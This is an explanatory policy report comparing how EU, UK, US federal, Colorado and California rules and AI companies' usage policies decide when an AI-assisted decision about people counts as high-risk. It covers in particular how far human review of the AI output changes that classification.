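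Colorado's test depends on how the price affects access. Suppose two people with similar finances each want to borrow $10,000 for a year and repay it at the end. One is offered 8% and would owe $800 in interest, while the other is offered 24% and would owe $2,400. If the second person has to give up the loan, the price has had the same effect as a refusal. A slightly higher rate that the person can easily afford would probably not count, nor would a personalised price for shoes, because shoes are not a covered domain. European data protection authorities take a similar view of the GDPR. Under their guidelines on automated decisions, personalised pricing can have a significant effect if prohibitively high prices bar someone from a good or service.

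This is a better test than the EU's distinction between scoring and pricing, but harder to apply, because the lender usually does not know why a customer declined the offer. The lender would have to compare acceptance rates at different prices among customers with similar finances.

### Advertising and content moderation

Colorado and California both exclude advertising. The EU draft excludes personalised marketing from the credit category as long as the classification of customers isn't used to judge their creditworthiness. The usual argument is that an advertisement isn't a decision about the person, who can ignore it and apply elsewhere.

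The argument fails when people learn of an opportunity only through the advertisement. Someone who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it, so Annex III lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use. In their guidelines, the data protection authorities accept that most targeted advertising has no significant effect, but they make an exception for some advertising that exploits a person's weaknesses. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may fall further into debt.

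Content moderation, the removal or demotion of what people post online, is also outside Colorado's law and has no category in Annex III. The EU covers it in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons and handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff. A separate law is practical because a large platform moderates far more posts than anyone could assess individually. Removing one joke has a trivial effect, but closing the account through which someone earns a living may well be "similarly significant" under the GDPR. A platform should therefore assess account closures separately from the removal of single posts.

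### Emergency calls

Annex III includes tools that evaluate or classify emergency calls, send out police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide who gets help first. The European Commission's draft includes even a tool that only alerts the call-taker when a waiting call sounds life-threatening. The call-taker still decides, but people's lives may depend on the alert.

The draft excludes transcription tools from the category, even those that pick out keywords from a panicked caller's speech, because they do not themselves classify the call. This probably gives too much weight to the label "transcription". If the transcript drops "not" from "not breathing", the call-taker may misjudge the urgency, and a keyword display can direct attention much as a score does. An emergency service should test such a tool on noisy calls whether or not the law requires it.

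A model that predicts where a wildfire may spread is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also triggers the dispatch of crews or recommends where to send them.

Rules that focus on access and eligibility fit emergency calls poorly. The caller doesn't submit an application or receive a formal refusal, and a right to ask for reconsideration doesn't help someone who needed an ambulance immediately. M-25-21 and the Korean Act address such cases more directly by listing health and physical safety as separate interests.

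### AI companies' usage policies

Companies that sell general-purpose models also distinguish consequential uses from other uses in the terms their customers accept. These terms apply even in countries without an AI law, and they usually require some human involvement.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 sets extra conditions for using AI in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. A qualified professional must review any advice or decision that directly affects consumers before it becomes final, and Anthropic's customer must disclose the use of AI. Anthropic said these conditions apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses.

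OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement, migration and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions in high-risk fields that materially harm individual rights if there is no human supervision. Its examples of these fields include employment, healthcare, finance, housing, insurance and social welfare. Both policies would clearly cover the benefits office's claims tool, while Anthropic's list has no entry for public benefits.

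All three policies combine a list with a test of effect, much as the newer laws do. But they are much weaker than a law, because the provider rarely sees what a customer does with an answer, and a refused claimant is not a party to the contract. They also specify little about what a reviewer must do, so an office could spend a few seconds approving each recommendation and argue that it had complied.

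The provider's terms can still affect how the EU classifies a general-purpose system, because the classification depends on whether the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A policy that allows hiring or benefits decisions only with human review does not exclude them. If anything, it is evidence that the provider expected those uses. Companies change these policies often, so the deployer should keep a dated copy with its inventory entry.

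### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A few days before the first of these dates, the EU postponed both through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation bears the date 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, there are two new dates:

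- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, education, credit and benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The national authorities that will enforce the Act were also late to form. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses also lobbied for a two-year pause.

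The European Commission has not adopted final guidelines on classification and still presents its text of 19 May 2026 as a draft. Mayer Brown (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission had adopted final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, but that those on classification were still a draft. The disputed boundaries could therefore still change, and an organisation that relies on one of the draft's examples should note which version it used and check later for changes.

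Some public bodies and companies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) confirms that this duty begins on 2 December 2027. The draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

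Under the Commission's draft, systems already on the market are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. However, Slaughter and May's *guidelines on how to comply with high risk ai finally published* warned that the provisions still referred to a cut-off date of 2 August 2026. On that reading, a system launched between then and December 2027 would not be exempt. Providers should check the amended Article 111 before relying on this exemption.

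### Narrow lists and broad ones

The European Commission argues that a limited list keeps the rules proportionate and spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden, even within the eight areas. Business groups make a similar argument about cost. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the expense of the state's draft regulations, and the state's privacy regulator later removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the definition of a significant decision. The argument has merit beyond self-interest. If every use of an office assistant needed a full assessment, staff would fill in the forms without thinking and give the claims tool no more attention than the newsletter sorter.

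In a 2024 paper on mandatory safeguards, the Australian government proposed defining high-risk AI by broad principles, such as the severity and extent of harm to rights, health and safety, partly because principles can adapt as the technology changes. It has since dropped the plan for mandatory safeguards. In Europe, more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, objected in 2023 to letting providers exempt systems that were on the list, arguing that companies would be judging their own products. This objection is even stronger against a general test, because companies would have to judge all their systems themselves.

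The two sides are partly arguing about different burdens. Wrongly including a use in a legal category may lead to months of documentation and testing, so lawmakers have good reason to be selective. The same mistake in an organisation's own first check takes perhaps an hour of someone's time. An organisation can therefore use the legal lists to find its legal duties and a broad test of effect to decide what else deserves attention. For example, under the present draft, an AI tool that a health insurer in the EU uses to decide claims for hospital treatment would not be high-risk. The insurer should still record the tool as consequential and ask how much of each decision depends on the tool's output.

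## Testing how much of the decision rests on the AI output

If an error could seriously affect someone, the deployer next asks how much the AI output contributes to the decision. A recruiter who invites the applicants a program ranks highest has left the choice to the program, while one who reads every application before glancing at the ranking may not have been influenced by it. Lawmakers disagree about where between these two cases their rules should begin to apply. California's test is the narrowest and covers only AI that replaces a human decision-maker. At the other extreme, human involvement does not affect how a listed use is initially classified under the EU AI Act.

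### California: replacing human judgment

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces human judgment when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they meet three conditions:

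1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

A signature alone does not take a tool outside the regulations. The person signing fails the third condition if they read every file but may not depart from the score, and the second if they have full authority but see only the score. The test is also narrow because it covers whether the person analysed the other information, but not how much weight they gave it. A manager who studied every file but deferred to the score whenever the two conflicted could still fairly claim to be involved.

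The 2024 draft from the state's privacy regulator also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by serving as a key factor in it, but the regulator later dropped that part.

Many employers don't need to apply this test because the regulations don't cover them. The regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofits.

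### The GDPR: "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, but data protection authorities do not treat a decision as exempt just because a human took part. Under their guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly against Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what their review contributed, and it considered their role little more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also found solely automated decisions,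 including penalties deducted from drivers' earnings.

In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice faced a different difficulty, because the automated system and the human decision-maker belonged to different organisations. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. On that view, the bank had made the decision using a score that only SCHUFA could explain.

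The court closed this gap by holding that SCHUFA's calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Since *SCHUFA*, whether a bank employee is involved has mattered less than how far the employee relies on the score. But the ruling set no threshold for "strongly", so a supplier of scores needs to know how its customers use them.

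The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Whoever assesses whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

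This definition largely puts the European reading into statute, but the rules for decisions that meet it have changed more. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent provides a basis for them. The UK now generally allows them if the deployer provides safeguards, including a chance to contest the decision, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. This change may have a welcome side effect, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it.

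### The US government: a "principal basis"

Under M-25-21, a federal agency asks whether the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. The word "a" means the output can be one of several principal bases. A footnote adds that AI can be part of the process in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for the decision.

In the Office of Personnel Management's hiring memorandum, Kupor treats this as a question about justification. The agency should identify what in fact justifies the decision. If an official examines the application independently and can justify the result from it, the output generally isn't a principal basis. If the official merely ratifies the output, it is one, even though a human formally decided. Kupor applies this to several common tasks:

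- **Checking minimum qualifications.** The tool may find and summarise the relevant documents. The official must still review the whole package, and should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone.
- **Recommending rejection.** If the official's recorded reason only restates the tool's reason, without checking it against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.
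- **Scoring and ranking.** An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring criteria and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can review how a score came about, it is probably a principal basis even when an official certifies it.
- **Drafting the criteria.** A tool that drafts interview questions or qualification requirements never sees an applicant. The use should still count as high-impact if the agency doesn't validate the draft against the actual duties of the job before using it.

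The condition on scores is hard for language models to meet. A model can write a fluent reason for a score of 72, but that reason may not describe how it produced the number. An agency would do better to have the model mark each criterion separately and cite the passage in the application that supports each mark, so that an official can check the marks and the total.

Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI to hire faster, with a target of 80 days, but the safest way to show that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision is to have an official read everything. The memorandum lets the official review how a score came about "in summary form". This saves time, but it could lead the official to rely on the score, which the test is meant to detect. If an agency reports both large time savings and independent review of every file, an auditor should ask how it managed both.

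These are the personnel agency's views, and M-25-21 takes precedence if they conflict with it. Hiring is also on the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact, so an agency that considers its tool an exception must document why.

### Colorado: "materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly set a much lower threshold. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than negligible) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm publication, notes that the statutory definition, unlike California's, does not address the role of a human.

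The legislature let the state's attorney general clarify the definition. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two standards for a negligible factor:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When a factor is negligible | Its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
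| If other factors mattered more | This alone does not make the output negligible | The output may be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence against influence | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average; other persuasive evidence of independence | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome fits that information, and the person had the authority and the expertise to decide on it |

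Standard 2 comes close to California's test, because a tool can fall outside the law if a competent person examines enough other material. Standards 1 and 2 diverge when an output has a small weight but still changes the result. Suppose a recruiter marks each application out of 80 and adds a tool's score out of 20. Ana gets 60 from the recruiter and 5 from the tool, a total of 65. Ben gets 58 and 15, a total of 73, and takes the last interview place. The recruiter's marks count four times as much as the tool's, so under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the tool's score was negligible. But without that score, Ana would have got the interview. Standard 1 handles this case better, because a factor that decides who gets an interview is hardly trifling.

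Under both standards, the department would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it (or it screened what the decision-maker saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer could then produce evidence to the contrary.

An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the standard, but its response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), objected to the presumption that came with it.

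The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that they retain a presumption that arises when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the deployer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output is also evidence for rebuttal.

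In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. According to Staney, an employer cannot rebut the presumption if its manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate.

In the wording Staney quotes, the presumption no longer requires the employer's decision to match the tool's output. The Chamber had asked the department to replace that condition with a test of independent review. Removing the condition without adding the test widens the presumption, which now arises even when the employer rejects the tool's advice. The employer then has to prove that it rejected the advice.

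As of 3 December, the rules were adopted but not yet final. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement in a challenge by the AI company xAI until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers have 60 days to correct a violation. An employer in Colorado should check the attorney general's page and the status of the lawsuit before relying on this wording.

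### The EU AI Act: human involvement does not affect classification

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a listed use is high-risk by default, whoever makes the final decision, and the system's role matters only if the provider claims an exemption under Article 6(3). This makes more sense given that the Act mainly regulates providers. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it cannot know whether a customer's recruiters will read the applications. It may sell the same ranking tool to one employer that reads every application and another that reads none. California and Colorado place most of their duties on deployers, who know, or can find out, how their own staff work.

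### One ranking of 500 applicants

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. A tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to interview. If the employer says that a recruiter reviewed the candidates and made the final choice, that is true of only 50 of the 500 decisions. The other 450 applicants were rejected because of their rank, without anyone reading their applications.

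In a variation of this example, the only change is that the recruiter reads all 500 applications before seeing the ranking, and then chooses ten. We assume that the recruiter understands the ranking and is free to ignore it, and that each law applies to the employer.

| Test | Recruiter reads only the top 50 | Recruiter reads all 500 before seeing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| California: "replace or substantially replace" | Covered for the 450 | Not covered |
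| GDPR: "solely" automated | Covered for the 450 | Not covered, unless the recruiter then follows the ranking almost automatically |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Covered for the 450 | Not covered, with the same reservation |
| US federal agencies: "a principal basis" | High-impact | Probably not high-impact, if the file shows that the applications justify the choices |
| Colorado, Standard 1 (proposed) | Covered | Probably not covered if the recruiter recorded a judgment on each applicant before seeing the ranking; otherwise doubtful |
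| Colorado, Standard 2 (proposed) | Covered | Probably not covered, if the employer can prove the review |
| Colorado, adopted rules | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

In the original version, every test covers the tool, including the narrowest. The employer would have only a weak argument that the recruiter was involved in all 500 decisions by choosing to stop at 50, because the recruiter learned nothing about the people below that cut-off. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects.

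California's test and the GDPR's probably do not cover the 40 rejections the recruiter made after reading the applications, because a person considered them. Colorado's presumption also covers these rejections, because the recruiter had seen the applicants' ranks, and the employer would need evidence of the review. A deployer that assesses a tool only once, for the whole process, can miss the difference between these rejections and the others.

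If the recruiter reads everything before seeing the ranking, only the answer under the EU AI Act stays exactly the same. The other answers depend on what the recruiter does after seeing the ranking and on what the employer can prove. If the recruiter picks ten people and then replaces six after seeing the ranking, the earlier reading does not show that the ranking had no influence. A dated list of the original ten would let an auditor see the change. Keeping such a list counts in the employer's favor under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the result would be much the same if the recruiter saw the ranking first, as long as the recruiter reviewed enough other material.

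The time available is a useful check on such claims. Reviewing 500 applications takes 25 hours at three minutes each, but just over four hours at 30 seconds each. At the faster pace, it is hard to believe that anyone weighed the evidence properly. Under Colorado's adopted rules, it is relevant whether the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, argued that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. Whether that is true depends on what happens to the cases that nobody reviews. If a lender's program approves the easy applications and sends the doubtful ones to a person, the program refuses nobody. In the recruitment example, the program sends 50 applicants to a human reviewer and effectively rejects the other 450. The lender and the employer could both truthfully say that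 their software only selects files for review.

### Whether human review should take a use outside the rules

All these tests involve the same trade-off. If human review exempts a use from the rules, a deployer can avoid notices, explanations and assessments by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. But if review never exempts a use, the rules also cover tools that barely affect anyone, and careful employers get no legal advantage.

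There are real grounds for worrying that human review may be nominal. Uber relied on a human team whose contribution it could not demonstrate. Federal agencies made 110 exceptions to the high-impact presumption, many of them based on the "principal basis" test. Some of those exceptions are surely correct, but each also saved the agency some work.

New York City's hiring law shows the risk of testing how much weight an employer gives an AI output. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would probably not cover Ana's employer, which gives the tool 20 points out of 100. Exemptions like this may explain some of the city's missing audits.

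Business groups in Colorado were more concerned about rules that are too broad. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose tools when a human keeps full authority, even if that person consults the output. CTA, the consumer technology industry's association, wanted to exclude any output that a human with authority to override it independently reviews, as well as outputs meant only as advice.

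CCIA's proposal relies too much on authority, which people can formally have without being able to use it in practice. The benefits office could tell caseworkers they are free to reject the claims tool's recommendation, but give them so many files that nobody does. CTA's requirement of independent review is better, but its exclusion for advisory outputs would undo much of the improvement, because almost any recommendation is advisory until someone acts on it.

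NetChoice, an association of online businesses, suggested a more useful criterion, which is whether the outcome would plausibly have differed without the output, although it wanted the law to cover only outputs on which a decision-maker substantially relies. This criterion is close to the statute's requirement that the output affect the outcome. It would also cover the score that kept Ana from getting the interview, despite the score's small weight.

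The best business argument was Crenshaw's objection that the presumption in the October draft "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool looks the same as one who copied it. The claims tool, for example, is right in 9,530 of 10,000 cases, so a perfectly accurate caseworker who ignored its advice would still agree with it 95.3% of the time, compared with 100% for a caseworker who copied every recommendation. A single matching decision is therefore very weak evidence that the tool influenced it.

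Crenshaw goes too far, however, in suggesting that the presumption removes the incentive for human review. A presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the main evidence against this one is a proper review. Review that leaves no record does lose its value. It also seems fair to ask the deployer for the evidence, since a rejected applicant cannot know what the recruiter read.

The Chamber also wanted to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as if-then cut-offs, because they involve no discretion. This is reasonable for a rule that rejects unlicensed applicants for a nursing post, because a licence is easy to verify and the person who wrote the rule made the real decision. But Robodebt and MiDAS also applied fixed rules, and both produced false conclusions from accurate records. A better exclusion would cover only cut-offs that use a verified fact directly related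 to the decision, so it would not apply to a rule that treats an average income as proof of fortnightly earnings.

Civil society groups thought the rules were too easy to avoid. In July, EPIC (2026), a US privacy research centre, and two consumer and children's groups asked the attorney general to close loopholes in the statute. In October, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. The same concern applies to the presumption, because an employer can decide privately that its evidence is good enough and send no notice. The applicant then doesn't learn that a tool was involved, and the attorney general has no obvious reason to ask for the evidence.

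Regulators have tried to spare harmless aids by excluding certain functions. Colorado's law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. This covers many office assistants, but a summary can also steer a decision. "Worked as a nurse from 2019 to 2024" reports a fact from the application, while "an experienced and reliable nurse" is an assessment. The August proposal defined an inference to include any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. An employer that wants to use this exclusion should tell the tool to leave out such assessments and then check samples of its summaries. A summary can still mislead by omission, so Kupor wants the official to have the source documents.

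For rules aimed at deployers, the best of these compromises seems to be a presumption that the deployer can rebut with records. It lets deployers get credit for real review while making it harder to pass off nominal review as real. It will work only if someone outside the team that benefits from the exemption examines the records. Without that check, the EU's approach is more reliable, even though it covers some tools that do little harm.

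### Measuring the influence of an output

An organisation can test how much its staff rely on an AI output by showing it to some decision-makers and hiding it from others, rather than relying on the staff's own impressions. Suppose the benefits office takes 200 claims for which the tool recommends refusal and divides them at random into two groups of 100. Caseworkers see the recommendation for the first group and refuse 95 claims. For the second group they see only the file, and they refuse 80. The recommendation therefore added about 15 refusals per 100 claims. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the office would need more claims to detect a small one.

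The office should repeat the trial with claims that the tool recommends approving, because the tool may influence caseworkers differently on those claims. It should also use ordinary caseworkers under their normal workload. If it tests only its most experienced staff and gives them extra time, it will learn little about how the other 10,000 claims that month are decided.

A trial like this measures the tool's average influence and cannot show whether it changed a particular claimant's result. It also doesn't show which group of caseworkers was right, since the tool may have pointed out problems that people would have missed. Neither limit matters for judging how much decisions rest on the tool. If hiding the recommendation changes 15 results in 100, the office cannot credibly classify the recommendation as background information.

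## Documenting that a use is low-impact

If a use fails either test, the organisation should write down why. Two sentences are enough for the newsletter sorter, saying that it sorts staff contributions for an editor and that nobody's rights, safety, money or access to services depend on the result. A tool that handles benefit claims needs a longer explanation, because errors in that work can hurt people and the organisation is arguing that the tool plays too small a part to matter.

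The EU, Colorado and the US federal government all accept arguments that a use is low-impact. In the EU, the provider makes the argument before it sells the system, while in the US federal government, the agency that uses the system makes it. Colorado largely lets each organisation decide whether to document its argument.

### The four conditions of the EU exemption

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system even though Annex III lists its use. The exemption does not extend to AI in regulated products. A system has to meet only one of four conditions, but the European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot argue that its system is harmless on some other ground. Its draft guidelines give examples on both sides of each line:

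| Condition | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade the child is applying for | Labelling the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar of an asylum or visa decision | Adding legal or factual grounds that the official did not state |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for departures from earlier practice | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
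| Preparatory task | Showing a caseworker the general law and guidelines on a benefit | Answering legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies |

A procedural task can still have a large effect. One exempt tool checks a job applicant's bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A lawyer whose membership is "not confirmed" may well be rejected, but the tool reports a fact that staff can verify, and they follow up any problem themselves. To rank or score applicants, the tool would have to assess how much each fact matters.

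The second condition requires a person to have completed some work that led to a result. The system may refine that result but may not change anyone's rights or legal position. The European Commission notes that lawmakers chose the word "improve" over "review". Yet it exempts a tool that compares a judge's draft ruling with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address. The judge might change the ruling after reading the list, but the tool is still exempt because it does not suggest how to answer the questions, a fine distinction that a tester can check.

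The condition on past decisions gives the system more influence, since its findings can lead a person to reverse a decision. Someone must therefore finish the original assessment first. The system may only compare afterwards, and a person must then review the case properly, using the original evidence. The system should also explain each discrepancy it flags. A benefits office could use such a tool to look for its own wrongful refusals.

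Preparatory tasks come before the assessment and supply general material for it. The draft guidelines describe three tools for caseworkers. A tool that supplies references to the general law can be exempt. A chatbot that looks up facts such as the applicant's age is also exempt, provided that the caseworker must review the information. A chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A single language model can do all three, depending on what the caseworker types, so a provider that wants the exemption has to keep its product from answering legal questions about individual cases.

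### Why profiling defeats the exemption

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if Annex III lists its use, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. A tool that gives each job applicant a risk score based on their records and online activity is profiling them. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. A customs tool that rates a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

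The rule makes sense because the four conditions all describe systems that leave the judgement of the case to someone else, and a profile is itself a judgement about a person. Without the rule, a provider could concede that its system profiles applicants but argue that recruiters give the profile little weight, which the provider cannot know before the sale. The drawback is that some profiles that hardly anyone consults will also count as high-risk.

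The person profiled may also be an employee. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. This could qualify as detecting patterns, but the tool is not exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A benefits office that uses a similar tool to check past refusals should have it report on the decisions and not rate the caseworkers.

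### The EU assessment, registration and inspection

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should set out:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system falls under a use in Annex III;
- which condition or conditions apply, and why;
- why the system does not profile anyone.

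Under the second item, the provider must admit that its system is on the list before arguing for an exception. A system that is not on the list does not need this document.

A valid exemption frees both the provider and the deployer from the Act's high-risk duties. The deployer therefore relies on an assessment it did not write and should ask for a copy before buying.

The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The European Union kept this duty in the Digital Omnibus but removed two items that the Act originally required, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so a buyer can see that it claims, for example, that the system performs a preparatory task, but the entry no longer has to explain why. Lawmakers considered the shorter form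 proportionate because these systems are supposed to pose no significant risk. That is fair for an interview scheduler, but the summary would have helped outsiders find doubtful claims.

National authorities can still demand the full assessment. They can also evaluate the classification themselves, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and require corrective action. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to get around those rules, they can fine the provider. Since this fine depends on why the provider misclassified the system, a reasoned assessment dated before the sale is good evidence that a mistake was honest.

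When one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office will usually be the supervisor, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, as Cuatrecasas explains. The office can carry out inspections. If a company ignores a formal demand for information, the office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

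The exemption and the duty to document it take effect with the other rules for Annex III, on 2 December 2027.

### Colorado's exclusions

The Colorado General Assembly excludes low-impact tools at three points in its law. The law does not regulate tools that people use "solely" to summarise, route or present information for human review, and it does not count clerical uses as material influence. Its definition of a consequential decision also leaves out routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage, narrow procedural tasks and some summaries.

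These exclusions overlap, but some are stricter than others. A tool that both summarises and scores applications fails the "solely" test. It might still come under the exclusion for summaries, which allows a score or inference that does not materially influence the outcome. The exclusion for procedural tasks allows no prediction or inference about the person. An employer whose summariser sometimes calls applicants "reliable" would have to rely on the exclusion for summaries and argue that the description did not materially influence the outcome. If the tool also classifies or ranks applicants, the attorney general's presumption of influence works against the employer.

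Colorado has no counterpart to the EU's rule on profiling, so a score that makes no difference to a decision can fall outside the law. This is a fairer way to regulate harmless tools, but it leaves more room for dispute about which tools are covered.

Deployers must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but the law defines a deployer as someone who uses a covered tool. An organisation that decides its tool is excluded therefore has no clear duty to record that decision. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap. The organisation should still keep a dated note of its decision, because it will need the evidence if the attorney general disagrees.

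### Rebuttals and waivers in the US government

M-25-21, issued by the Executive Office of the President, presumes that AI is high-impact if it helps decide benefit claims, check continuing eligibility or detect fraud. To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact, usually because the output is not a principal basis for the decision. The chief AI officer can overturn that finding at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the finding and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, so outsiders may learn more about the agency's reasons than about those of a European provider.

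Kupor's model wording for hiring tools has a blank for the specific facts of the workflow. The agency has to describe there what the official reads and records and how the agency checks the tool's accuracy, especially when an output could remove someone from consideration. Asserting that a human reviews the output is not enough. Even after a successful rebuttal, the agency must still protect applicants' data, make the process accessible to people with disabilities and give rejected applicants a way to seek reconsideration.

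In a waiver request, the agency accepts that the use is high-impact and asks to be excused from one or more of the safeguards. The chief AI officer must decide personally, report any waiver to OMB within 30 days, and certify every year that it is still valid. Kupor's sample request lists the controls that will remain, such as audit logs, and limits the waiver's scope and duration.

Kupor tells agencies to put the rebuttal and the waiver request in separate documents. Combining them would be confusing, because the agency would be denying that the use is high-impact while requesting a waiver it needs only if the use is high-impact. An auditor reading the Energy Department's waiver for its Los Alamos search tool, for example, would struggle to tell whether the department was relying on the waiver or on its finding that the tool was not high-impact.

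Under M-25-21, an agency can run a pilot without the full safeguards if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt out where possible. The memo sets no maximum length, so the certificate should include an end date. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit loses as much money in a pilot as in full deployment.

The American and European rules differ most clearly on translation. The European Commission exempts tools that translate benefit applications, reasoning that translation is unavoidable but does not decide eligibility. M-25-21 presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. The American rule is better because a wrong date in a translated application can lead an agency to deny someone the benefit, and a caseworker who cannot read the original has no way to notice the error.

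### One tool in four versions

Suppose a supplier offers the benefits office four versions of a tool that reads claims. Caseworkers make every final decision, and we assume each set of rules applies to the office.

| What the tool does | EU AI Act | Colorado | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files claims by type | Exempt | Excluded | Not high-impact, with a short written rebuttal |
| Summarises each claim | Exempt if the summary is neutral and caseworkers must review the source documents | Excluded if the tool does nothing else | Not high-impact if caseworkers decide from the documents and the file shows it |
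| Marks each claim "strong" or "weak" | High-risk | Presumed covered, unless the office can prove independent review | High-impact, unless the office can show that the caseworkers' own review justifies each decision |
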